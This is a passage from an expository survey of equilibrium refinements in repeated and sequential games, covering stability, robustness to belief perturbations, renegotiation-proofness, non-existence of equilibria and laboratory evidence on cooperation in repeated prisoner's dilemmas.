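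Norman (2018), in *Inefficient Stage Nash is not Stable*, applies this test to repeated games between two players who care only about their long-run average payoffs. Suppose both always defect. Player 1 could experiment by cooperating, continue as long as player 2 also cooperates, and otherwise return to defecting forever. If player 2 doesn't respond, player 1's long-run average payoff is unchanged. One possible pattern of mistakes has player 2 sometimes trying the same experiment. Under that pattern, experimenting gives player 1 a higher expected payoff than always defecting, so permanent defection is unstable.

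Cooperation backed by permanent defection is unstable for the same reason. Mistakes will sometimes set off the punishment, and once it begins, both players have a reason to experiment. Norman proves that if a trigger strategy leads to playing an inefficient pure equilibrium of the stage game forever, no set of strategies that play like it is stable.

By contrast, a set of strategies that play like "perfect tit-for-tat" contains a stable set. Under perfect tit-for-tat, a player cooperates if both players took the same action in the previous round and defects otherwise. After one player defects, both defect for one round and then return to cooperation. Norman's proof considers newcomers who play a different strategy but do well despite mistakes. Against perfect tit-for-tat, they must return to cooperation after every history and punish deviations as perfect tit-for-tat does, so their behavior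 stays within the set.

With discounting, an experiment has a cost. A player who cooperates with a permanent defector loses 1 in that round. If the other player is making the matching mistake with probability β, the experiment pays only if

$$\beta>\frac{1-\delta}{2\delta}.$$

The threat of permanent defection required the same confidence under doubt about payoffs, because in both cases a player chooses between lasting cooperation and lasting defection. The corresponding probability of a mistake is about 0.5% at δ = 0.99 and about 0.05% at δ = 0.999. For any given δ, rare enough mistakes leave permanent defection in place. Norman therefore proves only a weaker kind of instability for discounted games, one in which the players' patience may depend on how rare the mistakes are.

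Stability and dynamic robustness can give opposite results. Permanent defection is always dynamically robust in the prisoner's dilemma, since each round's disturbance is new and an unexpected act of cooperation reveals nothing about the next round. Under stability, a mistake can be a whole strategy, so one surprising move may begin a lasting change. Perfect tit-for-tat has the opposite problem. At the start of a round in which both players should cooperate, cooperating rather than defecting gains 2δ − 1 against a cooperator but loses 1 + 2δ against a defector. The loss is larger because two players who both defect return to cooperating immediately, whereas a player who cooperates alone loses 1 and then also goes through the punishment. A player must therefore be at least 75% sure that the other will cooperate, however patient they are, so the strategy never satisfies Chassang and Takahashi's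 criterion for dynamic robustness.

Stability rules out some well-known strategies, but it may not rule out any payoffs. Norman conjectures that stable sets can support every feasible, individually rational payoff list, including the payoffs from permanent defection. The strategies would have to be complicated, because they would need to punish attempts to cooperate after every history.

### A folk theorem that no refinement removes

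Weinstein and Yildiz (2009), in *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, ask what an observer can predict without knowing exactly what the players believe. Players have beliefs about the payoffs, beliefs about one another's beliefs, and so on without end. They call two situations close if these beliefs are nearly the same up to some high but finite level.

They also use a weaker standard of rational play than equilibrium. A plan is rationalizable if it remains after repeatedly removing plans that are not a best response to any belief about the others' remaining plans. If only one plan is rationalizable, no refinement can lead to a different one.

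Their argument applies to any Nash equilibrium of a game in which the distant future matters little, as it does with discounting. Take cooperation backed by permanent defection in the prisoner's dilemma:

1. For some payoffs and beliefs, which may be very unlike the original ones, this plan is a player's only rationalizable plan. Call such a player level 0.
2. A level 1 player is 99% sure that the payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma and that the other player is at level 0. With the remaining 1%, this player has the same beliefs as a level 0 player. The plan is a best response in the first case, because it is an equilibrium and the other player follows it. It is the *only* best response in the second. So it is the only best response overall.
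3. A level 2 player has similar beliefs about a level 1 player, a level 3 player about a level 2 player, and so on. The plan is the only rationalizable one at every level.
4. By choosing a high enough level and a small enough doubt, one gets players whose beliefs are as close as desired to common knowledge of the original payoffs. An observer who can measure beliefs only roughly, and only up to a finite level, can't tell the difference.
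5. The observer therefore can't be sure of any prediction that excludes this plan.

If the players are patient enough, the ordinary folk theorem gives a pure subgame-perfect equilibrium for any payoff list in the interior of the feasible set that gives each player more than their pure-strategy minimax value. In some nearby situation, that equilibrium is the only rationalizable outcome, and the players expect payoffs arbitrarily close to the target. Although each of these nearby situations has a single prediction, the predictions together cover everything the folk theorem allows. Weinstein and Yildiz call this an unrefinable folk theorem.

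The argument works against any refinement that discards a Nash equilibrium, including subgame perfection. In Ariel Rubinstein's model of bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to divide a dollar. With δ = 0.9, player 1 gets about $0.53 immediately in the subgame-perfect equilibrium. But any division at any date is a Nash equilibrium outcome. For example, each player can demand the whole dollar and reject every offer until the chosen date. Weinstein and Yildiz show that each of these outcomes is the only rationalizable one in some nearby situation. To rule out the empty threats, an observer has to assume something about the players' beliefs that no finite measurement could confirm.

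The theorem does not change the predictions that follow from Nash equilibrium itself. Payoffs still have to be feasible and individually rational, and the theorem does not give the same support to outcomes that aren't Nash equilibria. It also does not apply to players who care only about long-run averages, the setting of Norman's strongest results. An observer who assumes more about the players' information can sometimes predict more. For instance, assuming that players never doubt what they know about their own payoffs may rule out some empty threats. But the subgame-perfect equilibria of repeated games survive this restriction, so the folk theorem still holds.

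### Are the nearby situations plausible?

Weinstein and Yildiz also prove a version in which everyone knows δ and knows that the game is repeated, and is uncertain only about the stage payoffs. This answers a possible objection to the level 0 players, whose payoffs can otherwise depend on the whole history in strange ways. In this version, uniqueness holds for any finite number of rounds rather than for all rounds.

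They illustrate the method with a prisoner's dilemma played twice, where backward induction predicts only defection. The construction builds up three kinds of player:

- *Defectors* are sure of the usual payoffs, or nearly so, and always defect.
- *Learners* are almost sure of the usual payoffs and that they face a defector. They allow a small chance that cooperating is actually better for them, in which case the other player always cooperates. A learner defects first. If the other player cooperates, the learner concludes that cooperating must be better and does so in round two.
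- *Cooperators* have the same small doubt but are almost sure that they face a learner. Cooperating first costs 1 and gains 3 in round two, when the learner cooperates and the cooperator plans to defect.

If two cooperators meet, each is surprised when the other cooperates in round one, concludes that cooperating is better after all, and cooperates again in round two. This outcome isn't a Nash equilibrium, and neither player expected it. When the target is an equilibrium, the theorem ensures that the players do expect it. Still, players may have to infer their *own* payoffs from what someone else does, which is reasonable for firms exploring a new market but less so for people who already know what they want.

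The beliefs in the chain are also unlikely to arise from shared information. Suppose the players started with the same probabilities and then learned different things. A level 5 player is 99% sure of facing level 4, but a level 4 player is 99% sure of facing level 3. Both can be right on average only if level 5 players are at most 1/99 as common as level 4 players. Applying the same reasoning at each lower level makes level 5 players less than one 96-millionth as common as level 1 players. Before anyone learned anything, the most likely encounters would therefore be among players near the bottom of the chain, who often face someone with quite different payoffs.

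Chassang and Takahashi's definition excludes such cases because it requires unusual payoffs to be rare from the start. In their example with the number *L*, each link in the chain relies on a 50% chance, so the chain can only overturn behavior that requires more than 50% confidence. Weinstein and Yildiz allow links of 99%, which can support any equilibrium. Weinstein and Yildiz reply that only the players' beliefs at the start of play matter, and that these beliefs need not come from a shared starting point. This reply is fair if an observer knows nothing about how the beliefs arose.

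Takahashi and Tercieux (2020), in *Robust equilibrium outcomes in sequential games under almost common certainty of payoffs*, require the players to be nearly certain of the original payoffs at every level of belief, not just up to some finite level. Under this requirement, almost every finite sequential game has at least one robust outcome, and every robust outcome is strategically stable. If the players move one at a time and see all earlier moves, the only robust outcome is generally the one that backward induction predicts. A subgame-perfect outcome may not be robust. In one of their examples, player 1 can end the game with 2 for each player or enter a battle of the sexes with payoffs of (3, 1) and (1, 3). Ending the game is subgame perfect if player 1 expects to get 1 after entering, but it is not robust.

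These results don't contradict the unrefinable folk theorem, because an equilibrium can fail in one nearby game and be the only reasonable outcome in another. At δ = 0.4, for example, cooperation backed by permanent defection unravels when the players see the noisy number, but it is the only rationalizable plan for players in Weinstein and Yildiz's chain. Someone designing an agreement has reason to care about such failures, since the agreement should work in all the situations that might arise. To rule out an equilibrium as an explanation of observed behavior, one has to consider the nearby games where it is the only reasonable outcome.

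When patient players see each other's actions, the different robustness requirements allow nearly the same payoffs. Every payoff list that the unrefinable theorem covers is also the payoff of a dynamically robust equilibrium and of a Blackwell equilibrium, and if Norman's conjecture is correct, a stable set can support it too. The requirements differ in which threats the players can use to support these payoffs.

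## What is gained and lost as the concept gets stronger

Let $E(G)$ be the equilibria of a game $G$ under some equilibrium concept, and let $E'(G)$ be those that also meet an added requirement. Then $E'(G)$ is contained in $E(G)$. The stronger concept rules out every outcome that the original does, so it is at least as informative.

A stronger equilibrium concept may be no more informative than a weaker one. Subgame perfection removes tit-for-tat from the equilibria of the repeated prisoner's dilemma for almost every δ, but mutual cooperation is still an equilibrium outcome. The greater risk is that $E'(G)$, the set of equilibria under the stronger concept, is empty. The concept then predicts nothing, because "both players always cooperate" and "both players always defect" are both trivially true of every equilibrium in the set.

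Even modest requirements can leave some games without an equilibrium. *Strategic Equilibrium* (Van Damme 2002) discusses strict equilibria, in which each player's strategy is the only best reply to the others'. Players who randomize are indifferent among the strategies they mix, so matching pennies has no strict equilibrium. Melvin Dresher calculated that a large game with randomly drawn payoffs has an equilibrium in pure strategies with probability 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The milder condition of quasi-strictness requires players to use every pure best reply with positive probability. Two-player games always have a quasi-strict equilibrium, but some three-player games don't.

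Adding a requirement on the *objections* to an equilibrium has the opposite effect. The strong test becomes easier to pass if a deviator may hope only for continuations that also pass it, as in the earlier example of the three-action game played 101 times.

Refinements have another cost, which follows from a 1996 theorem by Bezalel Peleg and Stef Tijs that van Damme describes. Nash equilibrium is the only solution concept with these three properties:

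- A player with no opponents chooses whatever pays most.
- If some players commit to their parts of a solution, the other players' parts are a solution of the game that remains.
- If a strategy profile is a solution of every such smaller game, it is a solution of the whole game.

Any refinement must therefore give up at least one of them. In the stag hunt, a theorist who accepts only the equilibrium where both hunt stag gives up the third. If one hunter commits to hare, hare is the other's best choice, so the smaller games all support the equilibrium the theorist rejected, where both hunt hare. This seems a small loss if the hunters can talk and change plans together, and a larger one if they can't.

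### The concepts side by side

The table's last column covers the prisoner's dilemma used throughout, repeated by very patient players who see each other's actions. In the last four rows, the dilemma is played only once. "All" means essentially every feasible payoff pair that gives both players more than 0, plus mutual defection. The third column assumes a finite stage game in which players can randomize.

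| Concept | What it demands | Always exists? | What it leaves in the dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Nobody gains by deviating alone | Yes | All |
| Subgame perfect | The same after every history (weak test) | Yes | All |
| Credible | Also, a player whose plan differs between identical subgames gets the same payoff in both | Yes | Permanent defection |
| Strong test | No deviation pays in any subgame-perfect continuation | No | Nothing |
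| Weakly renegotiation-proof | Players never all prefer one continuation to another | Yes | All |
| Strongly renegotiation-proof | Also, they never all prefer another weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium | No | Efficient pairs |
| Strongly perfect | Every continuation is efficient | No | Efficient pairs |
| Strong equilibrium | No group gains by deviating together | No | Efficient pairs |
| Dynamically robust | Behavior survives slight doubt about payoffs | No | All |
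| Blackwell | One plan works for every high δ | Yes | All |
| Strategically stable set | For every pattern of rare mistakes, an equilibrium near the set | Yes, in finite games | Cooperation, and perhaps all |
| Program equilibrium | Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs | Yes | All |
| Contract designers: perfect Bayesian | No deviation pays, given the agents' planned response | No | All |
| Contract designers: robust | Also if agents change what they tell the deviator | No | All |
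| Contract designers: strongly robust | No deviation pays, whichever equilibrium the agents play | No | Mutual defection |

Eight of the fifteen concepts rule out essentially nothing. The table also suggests why some concepts can be satisfied in every game. If players repeat a stage-game equilibrium regardless of history, the result is automatically a Nash, subgame-perfect, credible, weakly renegotiation-proof and Blackwell equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, that equilibrium is permanent defection. The strong test, strong renegotiation-proofness, strong perfection and strong equilibrium all reject it, and none of the four can be satisfied in every game. When a concept excludes the history-free equilibrium, there may be no other equilibrium that satisfies it.

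The concepts cannot all be ranked from weak to strong. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, credible equilibrium allows only permanent defection, while strong renegotiation-proofness allows only efficient payoffs and so rules out permanent defection. Each concept can be satisfied in this game, but no equilibrium satisfies both.

### When the best choice is out of reach

A game can lack an equilibrium because a player can always do slightly better. Suppose a leader chooses whether to keep or share something, and a follower says yes or no.

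| | Follower says yes | Follower says no |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader keeps** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Leader shares** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

The leader commits to keeping with probability *x*, and the follower sees *x* before answering. If the follower says yes, the leader's expected payoff is *x* and the follower's is 1 − 2*x*. The follower therefore says yes when *x* is below 1/2, refuses when it is above 1/2, and is indifferent at 1/2.

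In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits and a follower responds. A strong, or optimistic, Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers. A weak, or pessimistic, one assumes that the follower does what is worst for the leader. (These names are unrelated to the weak and strong tests.) Under the optimistic assumption, the leader chooses 1/2 and earns 1/2. Under the pessimistic assumption, the leader can earn any amount below 1/2 but not 1/2 itself. No equilibrium exists, because for any choice below 1/2, a larger number still below 1/2 is better. But near-equilibria exist, since a leader who chooses 0.499 could gain less than 0.001 by changing.

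Subgame perfection requires the optimistic answer. If the follower says yes at 1/2 with probability *q*, the leader earns *q*/2 there and has no best choice unless *q* is 1. The follower has no reason of their own to say yes, and does so in equilibrium only because the leader would otherwise have no best choice.

Milchtaich, in *Polyequilibrium*, gives a similar example in which a buyer offers a price for an item that is worthless to its owner. The owner can sensibly accept any price above zero and refuse zero, but this strategy belongs to no equilibrium because the buyer could always offer half as much.

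Tie-breaking matters more when the leader can't break the tie with a small concession. Suppose the follower gets 0 in every cell of the table. An optimistic leader then keeps everything and expects 1, while a pessimistic leader expects 0 from any choice. An equilibrium exists under either assumption, but no small change in *x* narrows the gap between the two expected payoffs. The same problem arises when indifferent agents send messages to competing contract designers.

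### When the demands conflict

In the battle of the sexes with buttons, the strong test requires 2 for each player when only 3 is available in total. Neither player is narrowly missing a best choice. To measure how far such games are from having an equilibrium, we can ask how large a gain players would have to ignore. (These are direct calculations.)

| Game | Requirement | Gain that players must ignore |
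|---|---|---|
| Leader and follower | Equilibrium with ties broken against the leader | Any amount above 0 |
| Three people dividing 1 by majority vote | Strong equilibrium | 1/6 each |
| Battle of the sexes with buttons | Strong test | 1/2 |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma, δ near 1 | Strong test | About 2/3 per round |

In the voting game, for instance, the two people with the smallest shares can always gain at least 1/6 each by taking the whole amount for themselves. An equal division limits their gain to exactly 1/6 each.

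A large required tolerance doesn't always indicate opposed interests, however. In another of Milchtaich's examples, two players each choose a positive integer. A player who chooses *y* when the other chooses *z* gets

$$z-\left|1-\frac{2z}{y}\right|.$$

Each player wants to choose exactly twice the other's number, which they cannot both do at once. At least one always falls short of their best payoff by 1 or more, so there is no approximate equilibrium for any tolerance below 1. But if they take turns doubling, both payoffs grow without limit. No such equilibrium exists because the numbers have no upper bound. With a cap of *K*, both would choose *K* and get *K* − 1.

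In games between contract designers, an abrupt change in what is feasible can put the designers' choices in conflict. *Existence of Equilibrium Mechanisms in Generalized Principal-Agent Problems with Interacting Teams* (Roberson, 2026) works through Myerson's example of two principals, each with one privately informed team member. If principal 2 always chooses action C, principal 1 does best to match the action to the member's report. If principal 2 chooses anything else with even a tiny probability, the set of mechanisms that produce truthful reports shrinks suddenly, and principal 1 does best to always choose C. The principals' best replies therefore cycle. Roberson's conditions for existence include one on production, which requires that small changes in what team members do change the probabilities of the teams' winnings only slightly.

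### Accepting approximate equilibria

The simplest remedy is to let players ignore small gains. This works for the leader, and Frug and Gavan used it to restore renegotiation-proof plans for the adviser who keeps learning. It doesn't help in the button game unless players ignore gains so large that we would be studying a different question.

Even a small tolerance can allow outcomes that exact equilibrium excludes. In the prisoner's dilemma played exactly 100 times, suppose both players cooperate throughout and threaten to defect for the rest of the game if the other defects. A player then gains most by defecting only in round 100, which raises their total from 200 to 201. If players ignore a total gain of 1, or 0.01 per round, cooperation in every round becomes an approximate equilibrium. This may well be a realistic prediction, but the game again has many equilibrium outcomes, which backward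 induction had reduced to one.

### Predicting a set of strategies

Another remedy is to make the solution a set of strategies. Kohlberg and Mertens did this with strategic stability. Every finite game has a stable set, even when no single equilibrium withstands every pattern of mistakes. Van Damme notes that Nash had argued that a rational prediction should be unique, and a set-valued solution gives up that aim. Catonini objects that stability doesn't explain what the players should agree on or believe.

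In Milchtaich's polyequilibrium, each player keeps a set of strategies and rules out the rest. For every strategy ruled out, the player must have kept one that does at least as well against every combination of strategies the others have kept. A prediction counts only if it is true of every combination that remains. In the trading example, the buyer keeps all prices above zero and up to some small ε, and the owner accepts any positive price, so the prediction is that they trade at a price in that range.

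The concept can also support predictions that no pure equilibrium supports:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **M** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 |

The only pure equilibrium is (T, L), which gives each player 1. But if player 1 plays only M or B, and player 2 plays only C or R, neither has a reason to use the strategy they left out. Both players then get at least 2, though the concept doesn't predict which of them gets 3.

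A polyequilibrium always exists, because the set of all strategies is one: no strategy is excluded, so no exclusion needs to be justified. But that polyequilibrium gives no prediction beyond the rules of the game, so the question becomes whether a game has an informative one. The concept also doesn't narrow the set of outcomes that folk theorems support. Every Nash equilibrium is a polyequilibrium with one strategy per player, so each of those outcomes remains a justified prediction.

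### Leaving the agreement incomplete

An equilibrium specifies what everyone does after every history, which is more than most real agreements do. Catonini shows that requiring this much detail can exclude sensible agreements. Ann and Bob first play the game on the left. If Ann chooses N and Bob chooses E, they then play the game on the right.

| First stage | Bob: W | Bob: E | | Second stage | Bob: L | Bob: R |
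|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: N** | 3, 3 | Play continues | | **Ann: U** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **Ann: S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | | **Ann: D** | 0, 6 | 3, 5 |

The second stage has only one equilibrium, in which both players choose each action half the time and Bob's expected payoff is 3.5. Bob would therefore abandon an agreement on N and W to reach the second stage. The only subgame-perfect outcome is S and E, which gives them 2 each.

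Now suppose they agree on N and W, and Ann adds that she will play U if Bob deviates. They don't discuss what Bob would do next. If Bob believes Ann, he can get at most 2 by deviating, so he complies. If he deviates anyway, Ann can conclude that he didn't believe her and will play L, which makes U her best reply. Her threat is therefore reasonable, and the agreement gives them 3 each, although it isn't subgame perfect. Some subgame-perfect threats fail Catonini's test, as in the market-entry example, so this is another pair of concepts that can't be ranked.

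A threat can be more credible when some players' behavior is left unspecified. In a four-player example from an earlier version of Catonini's paper, an arms producer, Dave, can stir up a conflict between Ann and Bob, and Cleo threatens to intervene if he does. In the conflict's only equilibrium, Cleo intervenes just half the time, so Dave expects a payoff of 3.5 from stirring it up and 3 from staying out. If he expects Cleo to intervene, stirring it up gives him at most 2, so he stays out. Cleo is willing to intervene if she thinks it at least 50% likely that exactly one of Ann and Bob will arm, which is a plausible belief because those two have not coordinated. Safe Pareto improvements likewise let players gain without first settling which equilibrium they would play.

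### Treating non-existence as information

One can also accept that there is no equilibrium and ask why. Restricting the players to finitely many choices can help answer this. If the leader must choose *x* in hundredths, an equilibrium exists at 0.49 even with ties broken pessimistically. The original non-existence came from treating *x* as continuous, so we learn little from it about leaders and followers. If three people divide a dollar in whole cents, a majority can still overturn every division. This non-existence reflects a real instability in majority rule, which is a reason to look for whatever keeps real majorities together, such as party discipline or control of the agenda.

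Catonini criticizes economists for often blaming the model when it has no equilibrium and modifying it until a subgame-perfect equilibrium appears, though the players may really be unable to reach a precise agreement. But an equilibrium can also fail to exist because the requirement is too strong, as in the button game, where under the strong test both players can hope for their own favorite event at the same time.

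### What people do in repeated dilemmas

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma, with 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. Most of the experiments used repeated games, in which a random draw after each round decided whether the game continued. The probability of continuing corresponds to δ. Subjects played many games under the same conditions, usually against different opponents, so they could learn.

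To compare dilemmas, Dal Bó and Fréchette rescale payoffs so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. Let *g* be the gain from defecting against a cooperator, and ℓ the loss from cooperating with a defector. In the dilemma used here, both are 1/2. The table shows their estimates of how many subjects cooperate in the first round with these payoffs.

| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
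|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Inexperienced subjects hardly respond to the probability that the game will continue, but experienced subjects respond strongly. Across all the experiments, 17% of subjects in their fifteenth game cooperated in the first round when cooperation could not be a subgame-perfect outcome, compared with 53% when it could. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette concluded that cooperation takes hold with experience only if it is a possible equilibrium action.

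Subjects often don't cooperate even when cooperation can be subgame perfect. It can be whenever δ is at least *g*/(1 + *g*), whatever the value of ℓ, yet subjects cooperated less when ℓ was higher. With δ at 0.875, 86% cooperated in the seventh game when *g* and ℓ were both 1/3, but only about a third did when *g* was 1/2 and ℓ was 3.5.

A subject who isn't sure what the other will do has good reason to care about ℓ. Suppose the other player either always defects or cooperates under the threat of permanent defection. Cooperating is worthwhile only if the second possibility is likely enough, and the required probability is

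$$\frac{(1-\delta)\,\ell}{1-(1-\delta)(1+g-\ell)}.$$

In the dilemma here, the required confidence reduces to (1 − δ)/(2δ), the same as under slight doubt about payoffs and under experiments with cooperation. Cooperation is risk dominant if the required confidence is at most 50%. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that when cooperation was a possible equilibrium outcome but not risk dominant, subjects cooperated about as often as in one-shot games. When it was risk dominant, 63% cooperated in the fifteenth game, and more did so as the required confidence fell. Cooperation rates were high only when that confidence was far below 50%.

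These results do not favor dynamic robustness, even though it also depends on risk dominance. In the dilemma here, cooperation is dynamically robust for any δ above 1/3, because a defector can make amends, but subjects cooperated at high rates only under much more favorable conditions. They seem to compare two simple plans and overlook the more elaborate one that the theory permits.

The strategies people use support the same conclusion. Always defecting, permanent punishment and tit-for-tat accounted for most behavior in 15 of the 17 treatments for which Dal Bó and Fréchette report strategies. In one treatment with δ at 0.9, where subjects stated their strategies, 39% chose tit-for-tat, 17% permanent punishment and 14% always defecting. Tit-for-tat is usually not subgame perfect, and permanent punishment is neither renegotiation-proof nor strategically stable. Perfect tit-for-tat, which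 does well under stability, was never common.

### Renegotiation in the laboratory

Cooper and Kühn's *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* (2014) tested renegotiation directly. Two subjects acted as firms and chose a low, medium or high price in each of two periods. In the first period, the only equilibrium was for both to choose low. In the second, it was an equilibrium for both to choose the same price, whichever of the three it was, and both did best when they chose high.

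If both chose high twice, each earned 60 + 120 = 180 points. A subject who undercut the other by choosing medium in the first period earned 114, and the rest depended on what followed:

| Second-period prices after cheating | Cheater's total |
|---|---|
| Both low | 144 |
| Both medium | 204 |
| Both high | 234 |

Only the threat of low prices deters cheating. If players can renegotiate after someone cheats, they should switch to high prices instead of carrying out the threat, so the theory predicts that talking between periods will destroy collusion.

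Each subject played the game up to 20 times with changing partners. By the tenth game, without communication, 86% chose low in the first period and 4% chose high. Different groups then got different ways to communicate:

- When subjects could only pick from a menu of proposed prices, collusion rose at first and then collapsed. This happened even when the menu included threats. By the last game, 12% of subjects with that menu chose high.
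- When they could chat freely before the first period, collusion fell and then recovered, with 72% choosing high in the last game.
- When they could also chat between periods, collusion was higher still and never declined.

The content of the messages explains much of this. In the menu treatment, 90% of explicit threats named the medium price, at which cheating is still profitable. In the treatment with chat only at the start, explicit threats always named the low price. Subjects who sent such a threat were 40 percentage points less likely to cheat, and those who received one were 26 points less likely.

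With chat between the periods, the players did try to renegotiate. After one player cheated, someone proposed high prices in 89% of the conversations, and both players then chose high prices in 64% of those cases. But 73% of the subjects who had been cheated also scolded the other player, often rudely. A cheater who was certain of being forgiven would gain 54 points, or about 42 cents, so a fairly mild dislike of being scolded would be enough to deter cheating. Cooper and Kühn acknowledge that their evidence for this explanation is indirect. The 20 subjects who were scolded at least once cheated on about half of their agreements and didn't improve afterward, while the other 56 cheated on 2%.

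The payoff table doesn't include scolding, so the experiment doesn't refute the logic of renegotiation for people who care only about money. When a follow-up experiment allowed only fixed messages between periods, collusion didn't change. In a similar game with limited messages, however, Ola Andersson and Erik Wengström found in 2010 that renegotiation reduced cooperation. The prediction therefore seems to depend on whether the players can punish each other with words.

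### A stronger concept or a theory of selection

The experiments give more support to a separate theory of selection than to a stronger equilibrium concept. Subgame perfection is a good guide to the limits of what experienced players sustain, but further refinements don't explain which of the remaining outcomes they reach. Some of the most popular strategies fail those refinements. Cooperation also varies gradually with the confidence it requires, whereas a refinement either allows an outcome or rules it out.

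Work on communication has begun to take this approach. Andres (2023) assumes that talking reduces but doesn't eliminate a player's doubt about whether the other will cooperate, so the loss from cooperating alone still matters. *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication* (Andres 2024) derives a threshold for δ that differs from both the subgame-perfect and the risk-dominance thresholds, and finds it useful for predicting cooperation in the laboratory.

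Past experience also affects whether subjects cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that a subject is 12 percentage points more likely to start by cooperating if the previous opponent did so, even though the next opponent is usually someone else. If the previous game lasted 15 rounds instead of 5, the likelihood rises by another 6 points. Two groups could therefore play the same game and settle into different habits because of a few early encounters. A refinement based only on the game itself can't explain that difference.
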